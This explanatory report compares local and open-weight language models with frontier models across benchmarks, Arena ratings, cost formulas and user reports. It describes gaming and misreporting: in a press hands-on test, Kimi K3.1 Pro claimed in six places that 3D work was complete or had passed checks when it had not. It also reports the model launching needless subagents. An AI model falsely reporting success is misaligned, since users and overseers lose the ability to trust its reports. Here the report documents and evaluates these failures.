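The largest losses in these studies came from faults that a user can correct, such as a repetition penalty, a duplicated marker, a 256-token limit or a broken tool parser. These faults are hard to notice because each one makes the model itself seem weak. It helps to update both the engine and the model's files, since the Kimi K2 repair needed changes to both. It also helps to enter the developer's sampling settings by hand and to look at the raw text when a tool call fails.

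Buying a graphics card with more memory can reduce the errors caused by quantization. A 24-gigabyte card can hold a 4-bit copy of Qwen3.8-27B and about 7 gigabytes of context. An 8-bit copy needs about 29 gigabytes before any context, so it barely fits on even a 32-gigabyte card. For most people, a longer context window is worth the few answers that change at 4 bits. Small numerical differences between serving engines are harder to remove, but they can raise a score as easily as lower it.

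The main loss in performance from running a model locally comes from its smaller size. In Liu and Han's tests, Qwen3.8-27B had no quantization loss and a working tool parser, but it still scored 16 points below Claude Opus 5.5 when each model used its best harness. The 4-bit versions in Blagojevich and Sunderland's tests lost less than one point. The two kinds of test are different, but the large difference between these losses suggests that perfect settings would close only a small part of the gap.

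## Whether test tasks resemble the user's work

Even if a home user avoids every problem described so far by using new tasks, matching settings and a working chat template, the score may still be a poor guide to the model's performance on their own work. Predictive validity is how well a test score forecasts that performance. Low predictive validity is a separate problem from contamination, which makes a score too high even as a measure of the kind of task on the test. A model that scores 98% on school mathematics without contamination may still be bad at reconciling a company's accounts.

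A benchmark can rank models correctly even if it misstates how well they perform on the user's work. If every model succeeded half as often on that work as on the test, the ranking would hold, but a 20-point gap on the test would shrink to 10 points. Someone comparing a local model with a frontier model mostly needs to know whether both success rates fall by the same proportion.

### How test tasks differ from ordinary work

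| Feature | Typical benchmark task | Ordinary work |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | one complete written request | a loose request that becomes clear through questions |
| Marking | hidden tests, an answer key or a checklist | the judgement of a colleague or customer |
| Length | a small change or a single document | days of work that build on earlier decisions |
| Subject | popular languages and well-documented projects | private code, internal documents, unusual tools |
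| Feedback | none | corrections along the way |
| Upkeep | nobody uses the result again | somebody has to maintain it |

How clear a task's instructions are depends partly on how the work was turned into a test. OpenAI points out that people wrote the issues on open-source projects for each other, often with long exchanges between the maintainers and the contributor. A benchmark keeps the issue and the final fix but drops the conversation, so the description can leave out something that the tests require. Tests built from office work tend to give more detail than a real request would. In one task from the GDPval collection, described below, the model draws up a stage plan for a touring band. The request specifies which musician needs which monitor, where the drummer's monitor should point and how to number the outputs. A real band manager would probably send two lines and expect the technician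 to ask about the rest.

Coding tasks in benchmarks can be very short. In METR's sample of SWE-bench Verified, the original human fix changed about 17 lines on average, while the changes in an earlier METR comparison averaged more than 500 lines.

These differences can widen or narrow the gap. Unfamiliar subjects probably hurt a small model more, since it has fewer parameters for storing facts about rare libraries. Feedback probably helps a small model more, since it makes more mistakes that a person could correct.

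### Passing the tests and satisfying a maintainer

The maintainers of an open-source project decide which proposed changes, or pull requests (PRs), to merge into its code. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that pass SWE-bench Verified's tests.

METR recruited four active maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the benchmark's 12 projects. They reviewed 296 changes by five models, covering 95 tasks, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. METR counted a change as rejected if it failed the automatic tests. To check that rule, it had maintainers review failed changes for 27 tasks, and they found a good fix that had failed the tests on only one.

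Maintainers disagree, so METR also gave them 47 human-written fixes that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, which turns a raw rate of 34% into 50%. After this adjustment, acceptance averaged 24 points below the benchmark score, with a standard error of 2.7. Without it, the difference was 35 points.

Some rejected changes were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Others passed the tests but broke unrelated code or did not fix the problem at all. The maintainers also accepted different shares of each model's passing work. The models passed the tests on nearly the same number of the 95 tasks (61 for GPT-5, 60 for Claude Opus 4 and 63 for Claude Sonnet 4.5), but GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse.

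The study is less informative about current models because the newest one it tested came out in September 2025. None of the models was open-weight, so the study can't show whether open-weight models lose more under review than closed ones. METR doesn't consider the rejections a limit on what the models can do. The models had one attempt and no feedback, and better prompting would probably fix many of the style problems. METR found some sign that acceptance was improving more slowly than test scores, but the trend disappeared when it included only the models that were the best of their time.

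Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a benchmark that tries to grade code the way a maintainer would. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, worked with more than 20 open-source maintainers, who spent about 40 hours on each task. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, hidden tests check the change, and a checklist written by maintainers covers style, project conventions and damage to existing features. Cognition calculates that FrontierCode accepts wrong solutions 81% less often than SWE-bench Pro.

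The Context's *FrontierCode* (2026) included an open-weight model from the start. It lists Kimi K2.6, then the best open-weight model, at 37% on the full set of 150 tasks and 16% on the hardest 100, against 51.8% and 34.3% for Claude Opus 4.8. The odds implied by these scores were about 1.8 times as high for Opus 4.8 on the full set and 2.7 times as high on the hardest 100. Kimi K2.6 was therefore clearly behind at writing code that maintainers would want, especially on harder tasks.

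### Tests built from professional work

Most published comparisons concern code, but many people want a model for reports, spreadsheets and correspondence. Lambert expects open-weight models to struggle in specialised professions, though he concedes there is little evidence yet. Early results from *APEX-Agents* supported him. In January 2026, Mercor tested eight models on banking, consulting and law tasks. The best closed model completed 24.0% of them, while the two open-weight models each completed under 5%.

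Results from the end of the year look different. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* uses tasks that OpenAI collected from 44 occupations. Each model works with a command line and a web browser and produces a finished document. A judge compares two models' documents without knowing which model produced each, and the results determine each model's Elo rating. As on CAISI's scale, a 400-point lead means tenfold odds of winning. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1,866 and Kimi K3.1 Pro has 1,856, each with a margin of error of about 27 points. With a 10-point lead, the judge would prefer Opus 5.5's work about 51% of the time.

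A tie in these ratings is weaker evidence than it looks, because they show only which document the judge preferred, and a user might reject both. systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2* explains that version 2 set the scale using work by human professionals, but version 2.1 sets it by giving one DeepSeek model a rating of 1,600, so a rating is no longer a direct comparison with professionals. The judge may also reward presentation over substance. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that the original version used Gemini 3 Pro, a language model, to make the comparisons.

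The results table that Amazon (2026) published with Ergo lets readers compare the same models on coding and office work. Amazon built the three coding tests in the middle of the table from work across its businesses and kept them out of Ergo's training.

| Test | Work | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Ergo | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | coding, public | 77.9 | 74.2 | 71.3 |
| AI SWE | coding, held-out | 58.6 | 65.4 | 85.3 |
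| Ultra Long Horizon | very long tasks, held-out | 13.1 | 20.5 | 60.1 |
| Code Quality | checklist, held-out | 28.1 | 32.1 | 49.6 |
| AutomationBench-AA | office software | 73.3 | 70.0 | 69.5 |
| GDPval-AA 1.0 | documents and spreadsheets | 89.0 | 86.2 | 90.8 |

Ergo beat Opus 5.5 on DeepSWE but trailed it by 20 points on AI SWE, where Opus 5.5's odds of success were three times as high. On the two office tests, the open-weight models ranged from about 4 points ahead of Opus 5.5 to about 5 points behind it. Amazon's own tests probably suit Ergo, since the company's developers know this kind of work. Consistent with this, Ergo beats Kimi K3.1 Pro on all three of them but loses to it on most of the public tests. The 20-point deficit is therefore unlikely to be exaggerated.

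The near-tie on GDPval-AA 1.0 reflects the test's inability to separate strong agents rather than equal ability. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra solved 4.1% of the AI SWE tasks, yet scored 78.7 on GDPval-AA 1.0, only 12 points below Opus 5.5. Briefcase-AA, a private Artificial Analysis test built around longer business projects, separates the models more. Opus 5.5 scores 1,797 on it, Kimi K3.1 Pro 1,672 and Ergo 1,615, so a judge would prefer Opus 5.5's work to Kimi's about two times in three. But GPT-6 Astra scores only 1,570, below both open-weight models. The open-weight models' deficit thus seems smaller in office work than in long coding tasks, and it depends on which closed model they are compared with.

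"Professional work" is too broad a category to be much use to one person. Vals AI ran Ergo on its finance and legal tests, and the model scored 96.8% on real estate law, 94.1% on wills and trusts, 61.7% on financial analysis and 23.7% on tax work. The tests differ in difficulty, so the low tax score doesn't mean that Ergo is worse at tax than its competitors. But an accountant who relied on the legal scores would be badly misled. Overall, Ergo came 24th of 44 models on the Vals Index, behind 19 of the 22 closed models and four open-weight ones. That is a less favorable result than it got on the office tests in Amazon's table.

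Vals suits this comparison because, as Gradient's *Open vs closed model gap revisited* notes, it runs every model on a given benchmark with the same harness. Some of its tests are also private, including one on Canadian court cases and another on credit agreements.

### How small errors add up over a long task

A model that gets each step of a task right with probability p, and can't recover from a mistake, completes n steps with probability

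success = pⁿ

| Steps | 99% reliable per step | 98% reliable per step | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 98% | 1 |
| 10 | 90% | 82% | 9 |
| 50 | 61% | 36% | 24 |
| 100 | 37% | 13% | 23 |
| 300 | 5% | 0.2% | 5 |

Over 50 steps, a one-point difference in per-step reliability becomes a 24-point difference in success rate. Fifty steps is not many, since the afternoon with Kimi K3 in Claude Code took 115 requests. The difference peaks at about 25 points near 69 steps, then shrinks as both models come to fail almost every time. A short quiz would also show little difference between them.

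The formula also connects reliability with Mozilla's measure of the gap, the length of task that a model finishes half the time. That length is 69 steps at 99% reliability per step and 34 steps at 98%, so halving the error rate doubles the length. If frontier models finish tasks 1.74 times as long, as Mozilla estimates, open-weight models would make mistakes 1.74 times as often at each step.

Amazon's figures fit the formula fairly well for Ergo and Opus 5.5. The gap between them doubled from 20 points on AI SWE to 40 on Ultra Long Horizon. The formula implies that Ergo's error rate per step was 2.7 times Opus 5.5's on the first test and 3.1 times on the second, so a nearly constant ratio of error rates could explain most of the widening. Claude Fable 5.2 doesn't fit. It did worse than Opus 5.5 on AI SWE (78.7% against 85.3%) but better on Ultra Long Horizon (72.6% against 60.1%). Keeping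 a long project on course seems to be partly a separate skill, which shorter tests don't measure.

The formula assumes that errors are independent and that every error is fatal. Real agents' errors cluster, because a model that misunderstands a task at the start goes wrong at many later steps. Agents also recover from some errors by running their code, seeing it fail and trying again. If both models caught 80% of their mistakes, the 50-step success rates would be 90% and 82%, and the gap would shrink to 9 points. But a weaker model may also be worse at noticing mistakes. If it caught only half of them while the stronger model still caught 80%, the success rates would be 61% and 90%, a larger gap than without any recovery.

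Having a person check the work has a similar effect. Suppose the user splits the 50 steps into five parts, reviews each one and asks for a new attempt at any part that is wrong. If the reviewer catches every error, the 99% model would need about 5.5 attempts on average to get all five parts right, and the 98% model about 6.1. The 24-point gap in unattended work becomes a difference of roughly half an attempt.

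### When the weaker model is good enough

When a task is easy for both models, as many everyday tasks are, a large gap on hard tests makes little difference. For example, a frontier model with three times a local model's odds of success might solve 50% of hard tasks to the local model's 25%, but 99% of easy tasks to its 97%. If four fifths of a user's tasks are easy and one fifth are hard, the frontier model would solve 89.2% overall and the local model 82.6%, a gap of 6.6 points compared with 25 on the hard tasks alone.

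The benchmark tables published with new models consist largely of hard tests, because evaluators retire a test once the best models have nearly solved it. Lambert estimates that the focus of benchmarking shifts every 12 to 18 months. The tables are therefore a good guide to the newest abilities but a poor guide to how well a model summarises an email.

In *Amazon Ergo 1.0 for Agents*, Bien, a developer with a podcast, compares Ergo with Claude Opus 5.5 on a task from everyday use. An agent with 25 tools and four subordinate agents turns each episode's transcript into a title, a summary and a list of checked links. Both models processed one episode in about 3.7 minutes, chose the same title and found the same five people. Opus 5.5 cost $1.04 and Ergo between $0.21 and $0.35.

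The results still differed in ways that a pass-or-fail test would miss. Opus 5.5 returned 32 checked links to Ergo's 20, followed the example format more closely, and asked before including a personal detail about the guest, which Ergo included without asking. But Ergo opened the pages it linked to and found that one startup's team was joining another company, while Opus 5.5 had worked out those addresses from the company names. Bien judged Opus 5.5's advantages worth the higher price for this job. The comparison used a single run of each model.

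#### The cost of an accepted result

Amazon puts Ergo's average cost on AI SWE at $1.41 per task. The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) relays the company's statement that this is a tenth of Opus 5.5's cost, which implies about $14, and advises buyers to count retries and human review as well. If each attempt costs c for the model and r for a person's review, and succeeds with probability p, then the average cost of an accepted result is

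cost = (c + r) / p

| Cost of one review | Ergo (65.4% success) | Claude Opus 5.5 (85.3% success) |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $2.16 | $16.53 |
| $20 | $32.74 | $39.98 |
| $60 | $93.90 | $86.87 |

Opus 5.5 is cheaper once a review costs more than about $40, or 24 minutes of an engineer's time at $100 an hour. The true threshold is probably lower, because a model's retries aren't independent.

Price ratios also vary with the work. Bien's runs cost three to five times as much on Opus 5.5, not ten times. Among open-weight models, Kimi K3.1 Pro costs 1.1 times as much per task as Ergo by Amazon's figures, but almost three times as much per test by Vals's ($6.44 versus $2.18).

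None of these prices applies directly to a model run at home. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026), so its users rent it or run it in a data centre. For a local model, c is little more than the cost of electricity. Liu and Han's best-harness results on SWE-bench Verified were 79.3% for Qwen3.8-27B and 95.1% for Opus 5.5. If those rates held for a user's own tasks, the local model would be cheaper as long as a review cost less than about five times the price of Opus 5.5 per task. At $2 a task, a review would have to cost less than $10, which buys about six minutes at the same hourly rate. That may be enough time to read a 17-line change, but not a 500-line one.

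Heavy use of open-weight models suggests many customers find them good enough. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, which hosts such models, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice what OpenAI's service for developers handled at the end of March. Low prices explain part of that volume, so it isn't a measure of quality.

#### Working under close supervision

Frontier models have their largest lead on long, unattended tasks, which matters little to a developer who wants to approve each step. An experienced developer who reads every change already provides much of what a frontier model adds. The developer breaks the work into short pieces, notices early when the model goes wrong and supplies the project's conventions, so the local model never has to complete a 50-step task alone. Some developers would choose the smaller model even if both were free, because a model that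 can't work unattended for long forces them to keep understanding their own code.

Supervising a model takes time, however, and a developer can misjudge whether that time is well spent. In early 2025, METR found that AI tools slowed open-source developers down. The best models at the time could solve 40 to 52% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified on their own, less than Qwen3.8-27B can today. Whether a supervised local model now saves time depends on how quickly its user can spot a bad change, which no benchmark of the model alone can measure.

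## Preference leaderboards and what users report

People provide evidence about models that automatic tests can't: they vote on answers, describe their experience with a model, and either keep using it or stop. In a blind vote, they choose between two answers without knowing which models wrote them. This removes the influence of the brand, but the vote usually covers one short exchange. A report can cover weeks of work, but its writer knows the model's name and may have strong views about the company. Continued use takes time or money, so it is harder to fake, though people also stay with a model because it is cheap or already installed.

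### How Arena turns votes into ratings

The best-known preference leaderboard is Arena, which began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and later became LMArena. A visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor picks the better answer or declares a tie. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) gave the first ratings for nine models, based on about 4,700 votes. By 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) had 9.2 million votes on 427 models in its text ranking alone.

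A plain win rate would reward a model for meeting weak opponents. Arena avoids this with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every model a rating R and sets the chance that A beats B at

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

This is the formula CAISI uses for abilities and tasks, with the opponent's rating in place of the task's difficulty, and the fitting works the same way. A 25-point lead means that voters would prefer the higher-rated model about 54 times in 100.

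Ratings become more precise with more votes. For well-matched models, the 95% margin is roughly ±680/√n points after n votes. Claude Fable 5.2 had 5,842 votes at the end of November, so the formula gives about ±9, while Arena listed ±8. A margin of ±3 takes around 50,000 votes, so a new model's rank can easily change in its first weeks.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses these ratings to track the gap between open-weight and closed models. The last row of the table adds late-November figures from the weekly summary in IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), comparing the leader, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, with the highest-rated Chinese model.

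| Date | Open-weight model | Points behind the leader | Leader's expected share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Vicuna-13B | 174 | 73% |
| August 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | 7 | 51% |
| March 2026 | GLM-5 | 49 | 57% |
| November 2026 | Kimi K3 | 39 | 56% |

The index reports the March gap as 3.3% in its highlights and 3.4% in its main text. Both figures come from the same 49-point gap, divided by the closed model's 1,503 in the first case and the open model's 1,454 in the second. Neither percentage means much, because the zero of the scale is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 to every rating, the gap would fall to about 2% without any vote changing. The closed model's 57% win rate is the useful number, since it means voters still preferred GLM-5's answers to the best closed model's 43 times in 100.

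### What a vote rewards

Arena runs separate rankings for chat, building web pages and agents. The gap between Kimi K3.1 Pro and the frontier depends heavily on the ranking, according to IT之家's figures for the week of 23 to 29 November.

| Model | Chat rating | Web page rating | Agent score (net improvement) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1,502 | 1,822 | 27.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,507 | 1,820 | 19.1% |
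| Gemini 4 Neon | 1,512 | 1,765 | 18.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1,483 | 1,683 | 3.9% |

Fable 5.2 would win about 53% of chat votes and 69% of web page votes against Kimi K3.1 Pro. Fable's agent score is seven times Kimi's, but that score doesn't convert to a win rate in the same way.

Easy prompts probably explain much of the difference. If both models answer a prompt well, each gets about half the votes. If four fifths of the prompts are that easy and the stronger model wins 75% of the votes on the rest, it wins 55% of all votes, which is a lead of 35 rating points. On the hard prompts alone, its lead would be 191 points.

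Chat ratings can miss large improvements, as Moonshot's two latest models show. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of Kimi K3 with the same number of parameters. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reports that the training raised its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 from 13% to 67% and its Intelligence Index score from 44 to 55. Yet its chat rating is 5 points below K3's, a difference within the margin of error. Claude Opus 4.6 also has practically the same chat rating as Fable 5.2, which is about nine months newer. For people who mostly ask short questions, the newest models offer little that the older ones didn't.

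Small models also do well on short questions. Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model that fits on a home graphics card at 4 bits, ranks 84th, ahead of GPT-5 at high effort (113th) and OpenAI's o3 (119th). Arena rates IBM's Granite 4.1 8B, a much smaller model, at 1,305, which is 222 points below the leader. The rating formula predicts that it would get 22% of the votes in a direct match. That share reflects the many ordinary prompts on which people either can't tell the answers apart or prefer the small model's. It doesn't measure how much of the best model's work an 8-billion-parameter model can do.

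#### Length, style and confidence

Voters tend to favour longer answers, and when models search the web, the number of sources they cite also affects the vote. Arena corrects for some of this with what it calls style control. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which introduces the published ranking code, describes it as an extension of the Bradley-Terry model. In simplified form, the extension is

ln(odds that A beats B) = θ_A − θ_B + β(x_A − x_B)

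where θ is a model's rating in natural-log units, x is a feature of its answer such as length, and β is the effect of that feature on votes. The program estimates β along with the ratings and leaves the style term out of the ranking.

Suppose two models are equally good, but one wins 57% of the votes because it writes longer answers. Without the correction, its rating would be 49 points higher, a difference as large as the whole gap between the best open-weight and closed models in March. Arena also publishes a ranking without the correction, so readers can check whether a model's rank depends on its style. The correction only covers features that someone has thought to measure, so a confident tone or flattery can still win votes. Some of the length it discounts may also be useful detail.

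Voters also can't reward accuracy they are unable to check. Someone who asks about tax law because they don't know the answer will probably choose the more convincing explanation. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) goes further and concludes that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive a model is to typical users with typical questions. This is plausible, but the evidence it cites, which concerns how Arena samples and removes models, doesn't show what persuades voters.

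### How developers can raise a rating

That evidence comes from *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), which examined two million Arena matches involving 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which had submitted its own open-weight models to Arena. Cohere began the study after noticing that one of them appeared in unusually few matches.

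The most serious finding in "The Leaderboard Illusion" was that some developers could enter many unreleased versions of a model under false names, look at the votes and publish only the best one. Meta tested 27 versions in one month before the release of Llama 4. The published score would tend to overstate the model's ability, as the best of several benchmark runs does.

Arena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the effect of private testing is small. It calculated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and said that new votes would then shrink the gain toward zero. It also objected that the study's simulated gains of over 100 points depended on an arbitrary choice of how much scores vary. Arena's estimate is reasonable, given the margin of error after 3,000 votes. An 11-point gain raises a model's expected share of votes only from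 50% to 51.6%, but on the late November chat ranking it would lift a model from eighth place to third.

Access to data is a larger concern, since a developer can train on the prompts and votes from its own models' matches. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of all Arena data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts judged by a language model, so the experiment doesn't show that the win rate in human votes would rise as much. It does show that training on Arena's prompts helps a model answer similar prompts, but not how much of the gain would carry over to other work.

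The two sides also appeared to disagree about how often open models are shown to visitors. Arena put their share at 40.9% and accused the study of counting 8.8%. The study's 8.9% covers only fully open-source models, those with published data and code. Adding its figure for open-weight models gives 38.6%, close to Arena's number. They still disagree about whether that share is fair. Arena shows the strongest models more often to give visitors better answers, and says the largest companies have more of them.

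Removing models affects ratings as well. Singh and colleagues found that Arena had retired 205 of the 243 models without announcing it, and that 64% of these were open-weight or fully open-source. A retired model gets no new comparisons, so its rating depends on old votes and on indirect comparisons through other models. Researchers at the University of Michigan (2025) fitted several rating methods to part of two sets of votes and tested their predictions on the rest. Bradley-Terry rankings were accurate only when models had similar numbers of comparisons. Glicko, a method from competitive gaming, handled uneven numbers better.

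Most of these practices favoured closed models, so they can't explain why open-weight models rank so close to the top. Some of the practices have since changed. Arena says in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) that it lists only publicly available models and has published its ranking code and some of its data. In its reply to the study, it also promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes came in. It did not accept the study's main recommendation, to publish the score of every private version.

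#### Llama 4 Maverick

The case that most damaged trust in Arena involved an open-weight model, Llama 4 Maverick. The ranked version was labelled "experimental" and was not the one people could download. New votes can't correct this kind of error, because they go to the wrong model.

In the sample results that LMArena published with its ranking code, the experimental Maverick is rated between Grok 3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Those two models are 158th and 161st on the November 2026 chat ranking, and the released Maverick is 260th. The experimental version would therefore probably rank about a hundred places above the released one.

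Stanford HAI notes that critics also accused Meta of training on benchmark test data, and that Meta disputed the claims. In a 2025 interview that Willison quoted, someone from Meta argued that tests like Arena are skewed toward uses that don't match what normal people do with Meta's products. That may well be true, but Meta had an obvious reason to say so after the criticism. The lesson for home users is to check that the exact name on the leaderboard matches the name of the file they download.

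### Why reports diverge from scores

Reports on forums and social media can make a model look better or worse than its scores suggest, for reasons that have little to do with the model.

People are more likely to post about a local model when it has just impressed or disappointed them than when it works as expected, so posts cluster at the extremes. Their setups also vary, from a heavily compressed copy on a laptop to the original weights on a server, and many posts leave this out. When a user calls a model "stupid", the cause may be a bad chat template.

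Novelty affects opinions in the first weeks. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max entered Arena's chat ranking in early August in fifth place with 1,496 points, 13 behind the leader. By late November it was 26th with 1,484. Most of the drop in rank came from newer models, but Qwen also lost 12 points, and its first rating was probably a little high by chance. On the web page ranking, Kimi K3 fell from second place to 23rd between August and November, while its rating dropped by only 18 points. August posts that call either model "top five" are now out of date.

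Early impressions often rest on the same few prompts. *技术至上的kimi，遇到了全球化难题* (数智奔流, 2026) calls Willison's request for a drawing of a pelican on a bicycle a test that follows almost every new release. The drawings are easy to look at and fun to share, but a good one is weak evidence that a model can maintain a codebase. Developers could also train for such a well-known prompt.

Loyalty to a company, a country or the idea of open models can also shape what people post. Compare the Cloud's *Kimi K3's benchmark results spark 'AI Sputnik moment' warnings among technology influencers* describes an analysis by the research firm GlobalData of social media posts from the week of Kimi K3's launch. The main topic was whether the US was losing its lead in AI, rather than what the model could do. The technology analyst Patrick Moorhead, quoted in Fortune (2026), called the response an overreaction like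 the one to DeepSeek in early 2025. Such posts add to the impression that "everyone" rates a model highly, but they don't report any experience of using it.

#### Undisclosed promotion

Some praise for models may be paid for. On 24 October 2026, just after Kimi K3.1 Pro's launch, an X user accused Moonshot of paying foreign influencers to promote the model and asking them not to label the posts as paid partnerships. The evidence was a promotion guide circulating on X, but 雷峰网's *Kimi K3.1 Pro 深度实测* describes the guide as unverified. Moonshot had not responded by press time, according to *Kimi半年三次道歉* (30 October 2026) in the Chinese business magazine China Entrepreneur (中国企业家杂志).

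The allegation mainly lowers the value of enthusiastic posts from the launch week, because readers can't tell which ones were paid for. It doesn't weaken the independent results, since Artificial Analysis ran its own tests. The problem also extends beyond open-weight models. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that in April 2026, Nikita Bier of X publicly asked Perplexity, an American AI search company, to stop "undisclosed promotion campaigns". Bier was replying to someone who claimed to have infiltrated promotion networks for AI and cryptocurrency products.

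#### How well people judge their own work

Even honest and careful users can misjudge how much a model helps them. In METR's 2025 trial, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI tools on each task. The developers expected the tools to cut their working time by 24%, but tasks with AI allowed took 19% longer. Afterwards, they still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%.

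The developers were wrong about the direction of the effect, and comparing two models is a finer judgement than comparing AI with no AI. A user who says that a local model saves "almost as much time" as Claude could therefore be wrong by a wide margin in either direction. People probably misjudge the time partly because waiting for a model takes less effort than writing code, so it seems shorter. Local models often make people wait longer, which could increase the error.

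METR's follow-up, published in February 2026, tried to measure the effect of newer tools. Developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR considered these figures unreliable and thought they probably understated the time saved, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had held back some tasks for that reason. The follow-up therefore had the same problem as forum posts, because the people with the strongest opinions helped decide which tasks entered the data.

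Users' impressions can still be useful despite both results. The developers misjudged elapsed time, which is hard to sense while concentrating on a problem. People are probably much better at noticing that a file is missing or that a model has generated the same question three times.

### What users notice before the tests do

Specific complaints of that kind are the most useful part of user reports. After Kimi K3.1 Pro came out, subscribers complained that it used up their allowances very quickly. One said that a single request to review a project's structure started five subagents and used up a five-hour allowance in just over ten minutes. A developer recorded 42,000 tokens for a message that said only "hello". On 26 October, Moonshot admitted to unnecessary consumption, promised to reduce needless agents and long output, and gave subscribers back 25% of their monthly allowance.

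Benchmarks had caught only part of this. Artificial Analysis found that a task cost about as much as with Kimi K3 even though Moonshot had cut its prices by a third, so the new model was using more tokens. But a model can get full marks on a benchmark even if it starts five agents where one would do, and test suites don't include messages as simple as "hello". The complaints were easy to confirm, because users could see the numbers on their own accounts and Moonshot could check its logs.

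User reports can also show differences between failures that a test counts as the same. Suppose two models each fail 30% of tasks, but one stops with a message that it is stuck, while the other marks the failed work as finished. They get the same score, but the second makes far more work for its user, who has to check every result.

雷峰网 found the second pattern in a hands-on test of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Before running 12 jobs, its reporters wrote the marking rules and sealed the correct answers in a file. The model found and repaired all four faults the reporters had planted in a simulation of a Mars lander. In a financial model, all 342 figures the reporters checked matched the company's published accounts. It did worse at designing a printable case for a small computer board. With the dimensions given as numbers, three of its four designs fit. When it had to read the dimensions from a drawing,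 neither of its two designs was usable, and the memory card couldn't be inserted in either.

More worryingly, the model reported in six places, all in the 3D tasks, that work was complete or had passed a check when it hadn't. One self-check recorded a pass for the position of the openings without ever trying to fit the memory card. Moonshot had reported 92.7% for the model on BenchCAD, a test of rebuilding 3D objects, but a buyer couldn't tell from that score that the model might falsely claim success. Twelve runs are too few to estimate how often this happens, but the test is much stronger evidence than an ordinary post because the reporters couldn't adjust their standards to fit the result.

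Users also complain about problems in long sessions that seldom show up in benchmark scores. Lambert has to restart conversations more often with open models than with closed ones. A user would describe the same weakness as the model losing track, such as forgetting an instruction from an hour earlier or undoing a fix it has already made. Most benchmarks start each task with an empty conversation, so they don't measure how a model does on its fifth task in a row.

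Failed tool calls are another common complaint, and Arena's agent ranking includes some data on them. For the week of 16 to 22 November, IT之家 lists the tool-hallucination rate, which measures invented tool use, for some models. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate in the top ten, 0.78%. Tencent's Hy4 had a lower rate, 0.48%, but ranked only 21st, so avoiding invented tool calls is evidently not enough to finish the work. How a model responds when a legitimate command fails may matter more. Users can describe in detail whether it reads the error message, tries another way, or repeats the same command until it reaches the limit.

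### What people keep using

Leaderboards don't measure whether people keep using a model after the novelty has worn off. *Developer Routing Eclipses Arena Rankings*, by the investment research firm Sacra, compares Arena, which shows the answers a crowd prefers, with OpenRouter, a service that sends developers' requests to whichever model they choose. OpenRouter's data show which models developers continue to pay for once they have taken price, speed, context length and reliability into account. Sacra expects this data to matter more as companies move from trials to regular use. It estimates that OpenRouter's annual revenue grew from about $1 million at the end of 2024 to $50 million by March 2026, so the data now cover a good deal of use.

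People don't always use the models with the best benchmark scores. Lambert notes that Google's Gemini 3 had excellent benchmark results but hardly featured among the agents people were using in April 2026. The reverse is partly true of open-weight models, which customers use heavily through hosts such as Fireworks. Fortune reports that software developers around the world use GLM-5.2 and say it works almost as well as the top American models for less money. After Kimi K3 launched in July, demand nearly reached the capacity of Moonshot's graphics chips, so the company temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers.

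Several things besides quality affect these figures:

- Price is the most obvious. Arena lists Kimi K3.1 Pro at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a quarter of what Claude Fable 5.2 costs. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Flash costs $0.14 and $0.28. A company that moves its simplest work to a cheap model will show up as heavy use, even if it keeps the expensive model for everything difficult.
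- Privacy can decide the matter before quality comes into it. A doctor or lawyer who may not send documents to an outside service will use the best model that runs on the office computer, however far behind it is.
- Habit works in favour of whatever people already have. Lambert thinks that if coding ability levels off, much of the leading companies' business revenue could rest on existing relationships and inertia.
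- Token counts reward wordy models. 中国企业家杂志 reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro needs 1.6 to 2.4 times as many tokens as K3 for the same task. If every K3 user switched and did exactly the same work, a chart of token use would show growth of 60% to 140%.

Local use is mostly missing from such data, because a model on a home computer sends no requests through OpenRouter or Fireworks. Download counts are the usual substitute, but a poor one. Ollama's figure for "deepseek-r1", for example, combines the small distilled models with R1 itself and includes automatic installations and people who tried the model once. None of these numbers show how many people still run the model a month later.

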